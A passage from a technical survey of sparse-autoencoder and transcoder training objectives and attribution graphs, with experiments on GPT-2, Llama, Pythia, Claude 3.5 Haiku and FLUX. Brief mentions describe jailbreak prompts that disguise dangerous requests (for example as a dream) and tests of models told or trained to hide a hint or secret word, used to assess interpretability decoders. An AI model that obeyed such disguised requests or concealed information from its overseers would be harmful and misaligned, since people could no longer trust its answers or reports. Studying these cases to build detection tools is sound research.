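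Suppose latent A has a value of 3 and a slope of $0.2 \times 10^{-5}$, while latent B has a value of 1 and a slope of $4 \times 10^{-5}$. An ordinary TopK SAE with one active latent keeps A. With $\beta = 10^5$, the setting in the paper, A scores $3 \times 1.2 = 3.6$ and B scores $1 \times 5 = 5$, so B survives. (The average slopes along decoder directions were between 2 and 3 times $10^{-5}$, so this $\beta$ typically multiplies a latent's score by three or four.)

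The score only decides which latents stay active. B keeps its value of 1, the decoder works as usual, and the training loss is still the squared reconstruction error. Selection affects what the SAE learns because only the selected latents receive updates. B is trained at tokens where it matters to the output, even if an ordinary TopK SAE would have dropped it in favor of larger latents, and the decoder must learn to rebuild activations from latents like B. If $\beta$ is too large, both the reconstruction and the model's output get worse. Olmo and colleagues kept the gradient out of the loss because they found that including it tended to be unstable and computationally demanding.

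The slopes are closely related to the KL loss. Write $w_i$ for latent $i$'s decoder direction, and consider only the prediction at the current token. If the next token came from the model's own distribution $y$, the average squared slope would be

$$\mathbb{E}[s_i^2] = w_i^\top J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(y) - yy^\top\big)J\, w_i$$

This contains the same matrix that weights errors in the small-error approximation of the KL divergence. But a gradient SAE uses only one sample, the token that actually came next. The model computes the activation before that token appears, so the active latents depend on information that the activation may not contain. When the model gives the right token a probability near 1, the slope is close to zero in every direction, including the directions that produced that probability, so selection depends mostly on the size of the latents.

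### Output fidelity and steering

The main experiments used layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with short training runs of about 14 million tokens. At equal L0, gradient SAEs raised the next-token loss slightly less than TopK SAEs, mainly when more latents were active. Reconstruction error was about the same. The advantage in loss persisted in larger GPT-2 models. With 32 active latents per token, 34% of the gradient SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. The paper counts a latent as dead after only five batches without activity, so some of these may just activate rarely.

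The larger difference appeared in steering, which adds a latent's decoder direction to an activation to change the model's output. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues multiplied the direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns a final activation into token scores, to find the top-scoring tokens. They then added the direction, scaled to a fixed length, to activations. The top-scoring tokens gained over five times as much probability on average with gradient SAEs as with TopK SAEs, and other tokens gained less. The strongest latents of the two SAEs were about equally strong, but the gradient SAE did better on average because fewer of its latents had almost no effect on their tokens.

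This test favours directions that map directly to the output vocabulary, so an important latent that works through a later attention head could score poorly. The test also takes the target tokens from the direction itself, so it doesn't check whether they fit the texts that activate the latent. In a separate blind rating of 384 latents, three people found gradient and TopK latents similarly interpretable and end-to-end latents slightly less so.

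Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be insensitive to small changes around real activations. Gradients would then be a poor guide to the effect of removing a latent entirely. Later evidence suggests that they can at least predict the direction of the effect. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) removed single latents in four combinations of model and SAE. When removal had any effect, gradients predicted its sign correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for linear probes. This supports using gradients to pick latents for an intervention, but it doesn't show that training with them produces a better dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses gradients between training runs to decide which latents' encoder weights to copy into the next SAE and freeze.

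### A loss on interpolated codes

An SAE can be trained on the actual result of an intervention, which a gradient only estimates. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) tried this on three artificial languages with fully known grammars. Dyck-2 consists of matched brackets of two types, Expr consists of operator-first arithmetic expressions, and the third language is a small fragment of English. For each language, they trained a two-layer transformer with 128-dimensional activations and placed SAEs between the layers.

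Ordinary SAEs learned latents that tracked the grammar closely but had no visible effect on the output. One latent in Expr fired when exactly one more expression would complete the sequence, with a correlation of 0.97. Menon and colleagues clamped it to its maximum, to zero and to minus its maximum, and each time the model produced the same number of expressions. An adjective latent with a correlation of 0.985 had no visible effect either. In this grammar only a noun can follow an adjective, so the model needs to represent whether the current word is an adjective. Everything the second layer received had passed through the SAE, so other latents must have carried that information too.

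The proposed remedy adds a third term to the reconstruction and sparsity losses. Let $l_1$ be the code of one token and $l_2$ the nearest code in the same sequence. Let $g(l)$ be the logits that result from decoding $l$ and running the rest of the model. With $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 1, the new term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \big\|\, g\big(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2\big) - \big(\lambda g(l_1) + (1-\lambda) g(l_2)\big) \big\|^2$$

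The intervention moves a token's code part of the way towards that of a similar token. The loss then compares the resulting logits with the two tokens' own logits, mixed in the same proportions. Menon and colleagues chose the nearest token to keep the intervention small.

With this loss, the SAEs learned latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that did affect the output. Raising the adjective latents made nouns more likely, and raising the verb latents made verbs less likely, as the grammar predicts. Clamping a single adjective latent was enough to shift the mix of words. The SAEs had several latents for each part of speech, and further tests clamped groups of them at once. The control was crude, since the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the mix of words changed much.

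This loss directly rewards linearity, although the paper calls it a causal loss. It is zero whenever the output changes linearly between the two codes, and also when changing the code has no effect. The reconstruction term has to prevent the second case by keeping the information the model uses.

Menon and colleagues recognise the preference for linearity and argue that it favours latents that act through the MLP, because attention is more nonlinear. To test this, they clamped an adjective latent and then carried over only the resulting change in either the MLP's or the attention block's output. The KL divergence from the fully clamped run's prediction was 0.0065 with only the MLP's change and 1.38 with only the attention block's change, which was almost the same as without any clamping.

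This would also explain which latents appeared. The same words can follow an adjective, verb or adverb wherever it appears in a sentence, but the words that can follow a noun depend on whether it is a subject or an object, which the model needs attention to determine. On Dyck-2 and Expr, which depend heavily on tracking earlier tokens, the new loss produced no interpretable latents, although ordinary SAEs had found several. This evidence suggests that the loss makes some latents more useful for control but misses much of what attention does. The paper presents the loss as a proof of concept, and the models are tiny.

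### Predicting later text through a second model

End-to-end SAEs have to produce a vector that the original model's later layers can use. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, drop this requirement and train a second language model to read the code. Training works as follows:

1. Cut a passage of web text into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens each.
2. Run the subject model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the prefix and the middle.
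3. Encode its layer 15 activation at each middle token with a TopK encoder, which keeps 16 of 32,768 latents.
4. Turn each code into a vector with a learned matrix, and insert these vectors at the input end of the second model, the decoder.
5. Have the decoder predict each suffix token from these vectors and the suffix tokens before it.

If $s_t$ is the suffix token at position $t$ and $E(a)$ stands for the encoded middle activations, the main loss is

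$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p_D\big(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1},\, E(a)\big)$$

The decoder starts as a copy of the subject model with a LoRA adapter, and the adapter and the encoder train together. The decoder never receives the text of the prefix or the middle. Information about the prefix can reach it only through the middle activations, where the subject model's attention put it. The loss contains no reconstruction term, so the encoder can drop information that doesn't help predict the suffix.

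The target is the actual text that followed, which may differ from what the subject model would have written. Huang and colleagues also tried matching the subject model's predictions, but the interpretability of the latents levelled off earlier. They train on the model's behaviour only afterwards, when they freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder to answer questions about the subject model's assumptions about its user.

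### Comparison with ordinary and KL-trained SAEs

Huang and colleagues compared the encoder with three kinds of SAE trained on the same text. The first minimised squared reconstruction error, the second minimised KL divergence at the middle tokens, and the third minimised KL divergence at the suffix tokens. They measured how well automatically written descriptions predicted the activity of 400 latents. They also measured coverage by checking how accurately the best single latent classified user attributes such as marital status.

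With fewer than 36 million training tokens, the encoder did better than reconstruction SAEs with either 16 or 50 active latents. As training continued, its scores began to level off, and the reconstruction SAE with 50 active latents overtook it. Increasing the number of active latents didn't help the encoder as it helped the reconstruction SAEs. Both kinds of KL-trained SAE also levelled off, and their coverage even fell with more data. Those SAEs have no second model, so the plateau probably comes from training on outputs rather than from the trainable decoder. Huang and colleagues suspect that such targets are too easy to satisfy to provide enough signal. The longest runs used 144 million tokens, about a third of what Braun and colleagues used for GPT-2 small, so the comparison covers only fairly short training.

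The system as a whole did well at answering questions. Once pretraining reached 36 million tokens, it matched LatentQA, a similar decoder that reads the full activations, on two user attributes held out from fine-tuning, age and gender. It did poorly when a frozen SAE replaced the jointly trained encoder. Another test used prompts that trick the subject model into giving dangerous instructions. When the prompts disguised the request as a dream, the decoder named the dangerous topic in 50% of cases, while every alternative did so in less than 30%. But for one of the other disguises, the decoder succeeded more than three times as often when it read the full activations instead of the sparse code.

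In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues evaluated the decoder separately from the latents. They added a vector for a concept, such as oceans or denim, to the subject model's activations on the message "Hi." The decoder named the concept far more often than LatentQA or the subject model did. However, among the 16 latents most aligned with the added vector, an ordinary SAE's latents had relevant descriptions more often than the new encoder's. They conclude that standard SAEs may still be the best dictionary for studying activations. The new objective seems to produce codes that the decoder can use well without making the latents easier for people to understand.

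### What the second model might supply itself

The decoder is an eight-billion-parameter language model with its own knowledge of the world. A correct answer could come from the subject model's processing, or the decoder could recover the input text from the code and work out the answer itself.

Training on web text does little to prevent this. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026), which trains related decoders without a sparse code, points out that a decoder may be able to predict later web text from the earlier text without learning much about what the model is thinking. A limit of 16 latents doesn't rule out copying either. There are about $2^{196}$ ways to choose 16 latents from 32,768, and $2^{17}$ are enough to identify any token in Llama's vocabulary. The encoder may not use this capacity to spell out text, but some of its latents have descriptions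 such as "the name 'Luis'".

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested LatentQA-style decoders for both problems. On six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency, Llama averaged 0.64 when given only the text and the question, the same score as the decoder that read activations. They then taught a subject model facts about invented people, and a decoder that hadn't learned those facts got none of them right. When only the decoder had learned such facts, it still answered 12–45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Guessing may account for part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but a decoder that only reported the subject model's knowledge shouldn't have known the answers.

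Predictive Concept Decoders have a sparse code that these decoders lack, so the results may not fully apply to them. The tests of Predictive Concept Decoders also vary in how well they rule out the alternative explanations. In one test, the prompt gives the subject model the answer to a question about prime numbers and asks it to hide the hint. The decoder reveals the hint much more often than the subject model does when asked. But the decoder reads activations from the message that contains the hint, so it could reveal the hint just by recovering that message's text.

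The test on user attributes is somewhat stronger. The decoder receives activations only from the user's message, while an earlier system message states the attribute. The decoder does poorly with a frozen SAE, which shows that its own knowledge is not enough without a suitable code. Still, the code might simply repeat information from the system message.

The experiment with injected concepts is the most convincing because the word "Hi." gives no clue to the concept, so the code must have carried that information from the activation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) uses other tasks whose answers are absent from the input text, such as recovering a secret word from a model trained to hide it. Similar tests of Predictive Concept Decoders would show whether they can report information found only in the subject model.

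Even information that the decoder does get from the activation may not affect the subject model's behaviour. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability about half the time, and in 48 cases a strongly active latent had a description that mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support because a separate procedure wrote the descriptions, but the decoder reads that same latent, so the agreement shows at most that the code contains something about law. The evidence is better for Llama's mistakes in comparing decimals, such as judging 9.11 larger than 9.9. The decoder sometimes mentioned dates, and earlier work had corrected such mistakes by suppressing date-related neurons in Llama. A comparable test for the refusals would suppress the legal latent in the subject model and check whether it still refuses.

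## Predicting an MLP's output from its input

A transcoder is trained to imitate an MLP's computation by predicting the MLP's output from its input. A good transcoder can replace the MLP in the model, and researchers can then use the transcoder's weights to calculate how strongly a latent in one layer contributes to a latent in a later one. SAEs don't allow this calculation, because placing one on each side of an MLP still leaves the MLP itself unexplained.

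### Two losses with one target

Let $x$ be the input of an MLP at one token and $y = \mathrm{MLP}(x)$ its output. An SAE on the MLP's output computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,y + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and a transcoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

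Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave transcoders their first detailed test. In their version both models minimise the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

A transcoder differs from a sparse autoencoder trained on the MLP's output $y$ only in that its encoder reads the MLP's input $x$. Since $x$ and $y$ have the same length, the two models have the same number of weights. Ge, Zhu and colleagues trained transcoders with the same loss in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024).

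An SAE's encoder receives $y$, the same vector its decoder has to produce, so with enough latents only the sparsity penalty prevents a perfect copy. A transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP does to $x$ using a single row of ReLU units, few of which may be active at once. An SAE latent describes a pattern in the MLP's output, whereas a transcoder latent is a small if-then rule about the MLP. If the pattern picked out by its encoder vector is present in the MLP's input, the latent adds its decoder direction to the output.

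### From one latent to the next

The connection between two transcoder latents follows from the residual stream being a sum. Suppose a transcoder replaces the MLP at layer $l$. It adds $\sum_i z_i d_i$ to the stream, plus a constant, where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. At a later layer, another transcoder computes its latent $j$ from the dot product of the stream with the encoder vector $e_j$. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, the value of latent $j$ before ReLU is

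$$h_j = \sum_i z_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i) + e_j \cdot r + b_j$$

where $r$ is everything else in the stream (the embedding, the attention outputs, the other MLP outputs and the constant) and $b_j$ is a bias. Latent $i$ therefore contributes $z_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$. The first factor depends on the text, while the second is a fixed number that one can calculate without running the model at all.

Take a stream with two dimensions. An early transcoder has latents A and B with decoder directions $d_A = (2, 1)$ and $d_B = (-1, 2)$, and a later one has a latent C with encoder vector $e_C = (1, -1)$. The connection from A to C is $2 - 1 = 1$, and the connection from B to C is $-1 - 2 = -3$. If nothing else contributes to C:

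- On a text where A is 4 and B is 0, C receives $4 \times 1 = 4$ and is active.
- On a text where A is 4 and B is 2, C receives $4 \times 1 - 2 \times 3 = -2$, and ReLU sets it to zero.

A's contribution is 4 on both texts, but C is active on only one of them. We can therefore use the fixed weight to find what A contributes, but we need all the other contributions to predict C. Ge and colleagues similarly say that if the main contributor to a latent is active again on another text, the latent will probably be active too, unless new latents with negative connections are also active.

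The weight is the same for every input because the path from $d_i$ to $e_j$ is linear. The residual stream carries $z_i d_i$ forward unchanged, and later blocks can only add to it. If an MLP in between responds to latent $i$, its transcoder represents that response with its own latents. The analysis counts this as a separate path, from $i$ to the intermediate latent and then to $j$, with a fixed weight for each step.

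Suppose one SAE is applied to an ordinary MLP's input and another to its output. If one unit of a latent in the first SAE raises a ReLU neuron's input by 2, and one unit of the neuron's output raises a latent in the second SAE by 1.5, then the first latent's effect on the second through this neuron is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ per unit when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Whether the neuron is on depends on everything else in the MLP's input $x$. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons (with a smoother activation function than ReLU), so the total effect, summed over all of them, varies from text to text.

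This matters for general claims about the model. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an experiment on one text in which a latent for Polish surnames activates a latent after the MLP. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent. Averaging over many texts gives a more general answer but doesn't show how important the connection is on any particular text.

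Transcoder latents pass through a ReLU, so a transcoder is nonlinear, like an MLP. Ge and colleagues argue that the transcoder's nonlinearity is better because it applies to latents that people can hopefully interpret, while the MLP's applies to neurons with mixed meanings. This advantage depends on the transcoder being both interpretable and accurate.

Taking the same dot product between $e_j$ and the embedding of every token in the vocabulary gives a list of the tokens that directly contribute most to latent $j$. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list a de-embedding. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top entries were pieces of surnames such as "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko".

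### What attention and normalisation add

A latent can also affect a latent at a later token, through an attention head. The head multiplies the stream at the earlier token $s$ by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ and adds the result at token $t$, scaled by an attention weight $a_{ts}$. Latent $i$ at token $s$ then contributes

$$a_{ts}\; z_{i,s}\;\big(e_j^\top W_{OV}\, d_i\big)$$

In the toy example, suppose $W_{OV}$ turns A's decoder direction into $(3, 1)$. The fixed part becomes $3 - 1 = 2$, so with A at 4 and an attention weight of 0.25, C receives $0.25 \times 4 \times 2 = 2$. The fixed part still depends only on the model's weights, but the attention weight depends on both tokens. The formula takes the attention weight as given, so it accounts for the information that a head moved without explaining why the head attended to that token.

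Ge and colleagues also split the attention score, from which the model computes the attention weight, into contributions from pairs of latents. When "WebM" appears twice in a text, GPT-2 small predicts the second "M" partly by copying the first. The attention head that copies it attends to the first "M" mainly because a latent for "Web" at the current token matches a latent for "the previous token was Web" at that "M".

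They also found that a latent can contribute more than 100% of a later latent's value. In nested brackets, a first-layer latent for the opening square bracket accounted for 103–104% of the value of an "inside square brackets" latent at two tokens. At a token after the inner pair had closed, it accounted for 314%, because other latents, such as one for the closing bracket, subtract from the total. A large contribution therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the later latent is strongly active.

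Normalisation is a smaller complication. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the stream's entries before each MLP, rescales each entry by a learned factor and divides by the standard deviation. The first two operations are linear and fixed, so they can go into the encoder vector, but the standard deviation varies with the text. If the division halves the stream in the toy example, the contributions of 4 and $-6$ become 2 and $-3$. The division scales all contributions to one layer at one token by the same factor, so their signs and relative sizes don't change. It doesn't scale the bias, however, so it can still change whether the latent is active.

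### Sparsity, fidelity and interpretability

None of this would help if transcoders degraded the model's predictions much more than SAEs do. Dunefsky and colleagues trained both on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B at several sparsity settings. They measured L0 and the rise in next-token loss on 3.2 million tokens, replacing an MLP with its transcoder or the MLP's output with the SAE's reconstruction. At equal L0, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen on the larger ones. But for lack of compute they tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

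To compare interpretability, they took 50 random latents from a transcoder at layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE at the same layer. They shuffled the latents and judged each from the texts that activated it most, without knowing whether it came from the transcoder or the SAE.

| | Transcoder | SAE on the MLP's input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
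| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but fires on one token whatever the context | 6 | 16 |

With 50 latents each, 41 against 38 is not a meaningful difference. The last row shows a more striking one, with fewer transcoder latents that simply stand for a token. This could be because an SAE on the MLP's input has to reproduce the current token's identity, which is part of the activation, while a transcoder needs it only where the MLP uses it. The test is too small to support a firm conclusion.

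### The greater-than circuit

When GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", it favours two-digit numbers above 37. Hanna and colleagues traced this behaviour to a group of components, including the MLP at layer 10, and studied that MLP neuron by neuron. Dunefsky and colleagues later repeated the analysis with transcoders.

For a single prompt, they worked back from the output, computing the contribution of every earlier latent, keeping the largest, and repeating the calculation for each of those. This led to layer 10 latents that received their input from early latents through one attention head at layer 9, in agreement with the earlier work. Next they ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked the layer 10 latents whose values varied most. Using only the fixed weights, they found the first-layer latents with the strongest connections to these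 through the same head. The top tokens of those first-layer latents included two-digit numbers, which make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Finally, they computed how much each layer 10 latent raises the score of each possible year. The most important ones fire on starting years in a certain range and raise the scores of the years that follow.

The latents were compared with the MLP's neurons by keeping only the $k$ most variable latents (or neurons) and setting the rest to zero. When fewer than 24 were kept, the latents preserved more of the behaviour than the same number of neurons, and a handful of latents preserved most of it. Adding the 24th latent, which favours all the years about equally, sharply reduced performance. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP. The transcoder seems to give a short, readable approximation of what the MLP does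 here, but at least one of its latents makes the behaviour worse.

In case studies like this, researchers who know what a circuit should do may tend to find it. So Dunefsky and colleagues also tried to work out what randomly chosen latents at layer 8 represent without looking at any text. They could use activations, contributions and de-embeddings, but they referred to tokens only by number. One latent received contributions from latents for semicolons at the current token and from latents for years, surnames and an opening parenthesis at earlier tokens. They guessed that it fires on semicolons between citations in parentheses, and confirmed this by checking the texts. First-layer latents often stand for single tokens, so their de-embeddings nearly reveal the text. In most of the blind studies, the researchers therefore also didn't allow themselves to check which first-layer latents were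 active.

### A linear path beside the latents

A transcoder has a structural handicap. With $k$ active latents, a small change in the input can move its output only within the $k$-dimensional space of their decoder directions. An MLP usually has far more neurons at work, so it responds in more directions. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a linear path to make up for this. Their skip transcoder computes

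$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$W_{\text{skip}}$ is an ordinary square matrix with no sparsity constraint. Both $W_{\text{skip}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are initialized to zero, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the mean MLP output, so the initial prediction is that mean for every input. The loss is squared error alone, since TopK enforces sparsity.

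The comparison covers SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of several models and transcoders trained on the same MLPs, each on 8 billion tokens. The interpretability scores are based on explanations that Llama 3.1 70B wrote for about 500 latents. In the detection test, Llama used each explanation to judge which of 100 texts activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing would score 50%. The loss columns show the percentage increase in next-token loss when the SAE's or transcoder's output replaces the MLP's.

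| Model | Active latents | Detection: SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder | Loss rise: SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 72.7% | – | 83.8% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7% | – | 79.4% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
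| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8% | – | 79.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders beat SAEs on both measures in every row. A second interpretability test, in which Llama judged whether the highlighted tokens in a text were the ones that activate the latent, gave the same ranking. Plain transcoders were also easier to explain than SAEs, but on Pythia-160M they degraded the model's predictions more. Dunefsky and colleagues found plain transcoders at least as faithful as SAEs, but they used different models and an L1 penalty instead of TopK, so the disagreement could have several causes. The plain transcoder also did worse with 64 active latents than with 32, which is odd because more latents should make the prediction easier. Any single run may therefore be weak evidence.

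The interpretability gap may be due to the encoders' different inputs rather than the objective. In these experiments, the SAE's encoder received the MLP's output, while the transcoder's encoder received the MLP's input. Nameable patterns may be easier to find in the input than in the output. This would affect the scores because a latent's score depends only on when the latent is active, which the encoder alone determines. Dunefsky and colleagues gave both encoders the MLP's input and found hardly any difference in interpretability. Training an SAE on the inputs of the same MLPs would have tested this explanation.

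On SAEBench, SAEs and skip transcoders did about equally well at sparse probing, with a small advantage for skip transcoders in later layers. This surprised Paulo and colleagues, since training doesn't reward a transcoder for keeping information that the MLP doesn't use. Feature absorption was also similar, though the results were noisy. Changing the target doesn't remove the cause of absorption, which is that the code has to be sparse.

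The linear path has a drawback that these scores don't measure. Whatever $W_{\text{skip}}$ predicts involves no latents, so no explanation covers it, and Paulo and colleagues leave its analysis to future work. The linear path does keep the connections between latents fixed. If a skip transcoder lies between latents $i$ and $j$, its linear path adds $z_i\,(e_j^\top W_{\text{skip}}\, d_i)$ to the contribution of $i$ to $j$, again apart from normalisation. One can therefore still trace circuits through it, but some of the MLP's computation appears only as a change in the weights between other layers' latents.

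### Cross-layer transcoders

Often several MLPs in a row add to the same direction in the stream. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a circuit then contains a chain of nearly identical latents. A cross-layer transcoder lets one latent do the work of the whole chain. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use the following definition, where $x_l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, $z_l$ is the code computed from it, and $\hat{y}_l$ is the prediction of that layer's MLP output:

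$$z_l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\,l}\, x_l), \qquad \hat{y}_l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,l' \to l}\, z_{l'}$$

Each latent has one encoder vector but a separate decoder direction for its own layer and every later one. The training loss adds up the squared errors at all layers and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l}\|\hat{y}_l - y_l\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|w_{l,i}\|\, z_{l,i}\big)$$

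The vector $w_{l,i}$ concatenates all the decoder directions of latent $i$, and $c$ is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is nearly constant for strongly active latents, which should cause less shrinkage than an L1 penalty. The penalty also hardly depends on how many layers the latent contributes to. If the MLPs at layers 3, 4 and 5 all add the same feature, the penalty applies to three active latents with separate transcoders but only one with a cross-layer transcoder. This makes circuits shorter, but the transcoder may predict the right outputs through steps that the model doesn't take.

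Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents in total on an 18-layer language model, and with up to 30 million on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model at once and let the attention blocks run as usual. With the largest transcoder, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard, because it included only tokens that the original model predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement increased with the number of latents and was higher than with separate transcoders for each layer. Even with the largest transcoder, though, the modified model is a rough substitute for the original. Errors in one layer change the input of the next, and the transcoder was not trained on such altered inputs.

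Ameisen and colleagues say that training a cross-layer transcoder takes significant resources up front, but think the simpler circuits justify it. Some of this is due to the number of parameters. The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 of its layers. A latent in the first of these has 17 decoder directions and a latent in the last has one, for an average of 9. Adding the encoder vector makes 10 vectors per latent, compared with 2 in an ordinary transcoder, so the cross-layer version has about five times as many weights for the same number of latents. Ameisen and colleagues note that the rest of the method still gives useful results with ordinary transcoders, or even plain neurons, instead.

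### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrives at one output on one prompt. To avoid the poor match of the full replacement, Ameisen and colleagues build a version of the model that is exact on that prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns and normalisation denominators.
2. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's prediction.
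3. Add back the difference between the true MLP output and the prediction, as a constant error term for each layer and token.
4. Hold the stored attention patterns and denominators fixed.

The result gives exactly the same activations and output as the original. The only nonlinearity left is the one inside each latent, so each latent's value before that nonlinearity is a sum of contributions. The graph has a node for every active latent, every token embedding, every error term and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the weight

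$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$, directly through the stream and through the frozen attention heads. This is the contribution formula of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to latents with several decoder directions. A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. By default this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the explained behaviour.

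The error terms guarantee the exact match for any transcoder, however bad, so the match doesn't show that the transcoder is accurate. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so the graph shows the effects of whatever the transcoder misses but not what produced it. Testing how well the graph describes the original model requires interventions.

In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The graph shows one path that works out the last digit from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9", and other paths that estimate the size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of latents to the negative of their values. Negating the "ends in 6" latents disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if both last digits were 9. Negating the "ends in 9" latents should similarly give 92, but the model answered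 91. Across many prompts, the effects of the interventions mostly agreed qualitatively with the graphs. However, the interventions kept attention patterns fixed, which is also one of the graph's main assumptions, so they can't show what would happen if the change also redirected attention.

Because attention is frozen, the graphs omit some steps entirely. In another case, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later explained attention patterns through interactions between latents and added this information to the graphs. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic announced a library that applies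 the basic method to open-weight models.

The fixed weights between latents should in principle allow circuits that hold for all prompts at once, but in practice this is difficult. With millions of latents sharing one stream, nearly every pair has some connection. Two latents that are never active on the same text can have a large weight between them that never affects anything. For a latent that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights led to latents with no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues got a more sensible list by including how often two latents are active together:

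$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_s z_t]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\; (e_t \cdot d_s)$$

Here $d_s$ is the sum of the decoder directions of $s$ for the layers before $t$. With this formula, however, some pairs with tiny weights ranked near the top only because they are often active together. The ranking then depends heavily on the texts, so it loses some of the independence from the input that made the fixed weights attractive.

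### A matched comparison on an image model

Dunefsky and colleagues had to use the same learning rate for both kinds of model, and most of Paulo and colleagues' comparisons involve the skip path as well as the new target. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) isolates the objective more cleanly, using FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion transformer that turns noise into an image over several denoising steps, guided by a text prompt. In its first 19 blocks, image and text tokens have separate MLPs and exchange information only through attention.

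Mazur and colleagues studied six MLPs, one for each of the two kinds of token in an early, a middle and a late block. For each MLP, they trained three transcoders and three SAEs with different sparsity penalties. All had the same architecture, training setup and information about the current denoising step. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP's output from the output itself, while the transcoders predicted it from the MLP's input. At equal L0, the transcoders' squared error was about the same as the SAEs' or modestly lower for all six MLPs.

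An MLP's input determines its output completely, so a transcoder lacks no information even though it doesn't see the output it predicts. If the patterns that matter are easier to separate in the input, its encoder may even have an easier job than one that sees the output, which could explain how a transcoder could do better. The comparison covers only sparsity and squared error, so it doesn't address whether the objective makes latents easier to interpret. It does suggest that the new target doesn't make reconstruction worse, even without a linear path beside the latents.

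The transcoders took fairly little compute to train. Each has about 304 million parameters, and a group of six took about ten hours on one H100 GPU. At that rate, the 32 that Mazur and colleagues used for circuit tracing would take a little over 50 hours. Computing a single attribution graph took about 40 minutes. When they replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders at once, the final images kept their overall composition but differed in fine detail. Before decoding into pixels, their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.78.

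Their graphs use the same frozen attention, frozen denominators and error terms as in language models. Other latents accounted for 84% of the target latent's value before ReLU when the target processes text, but only 46% when it processes the image. Error terms made up another 30% for image latents, so a good part of the explanation for these latents is missing.

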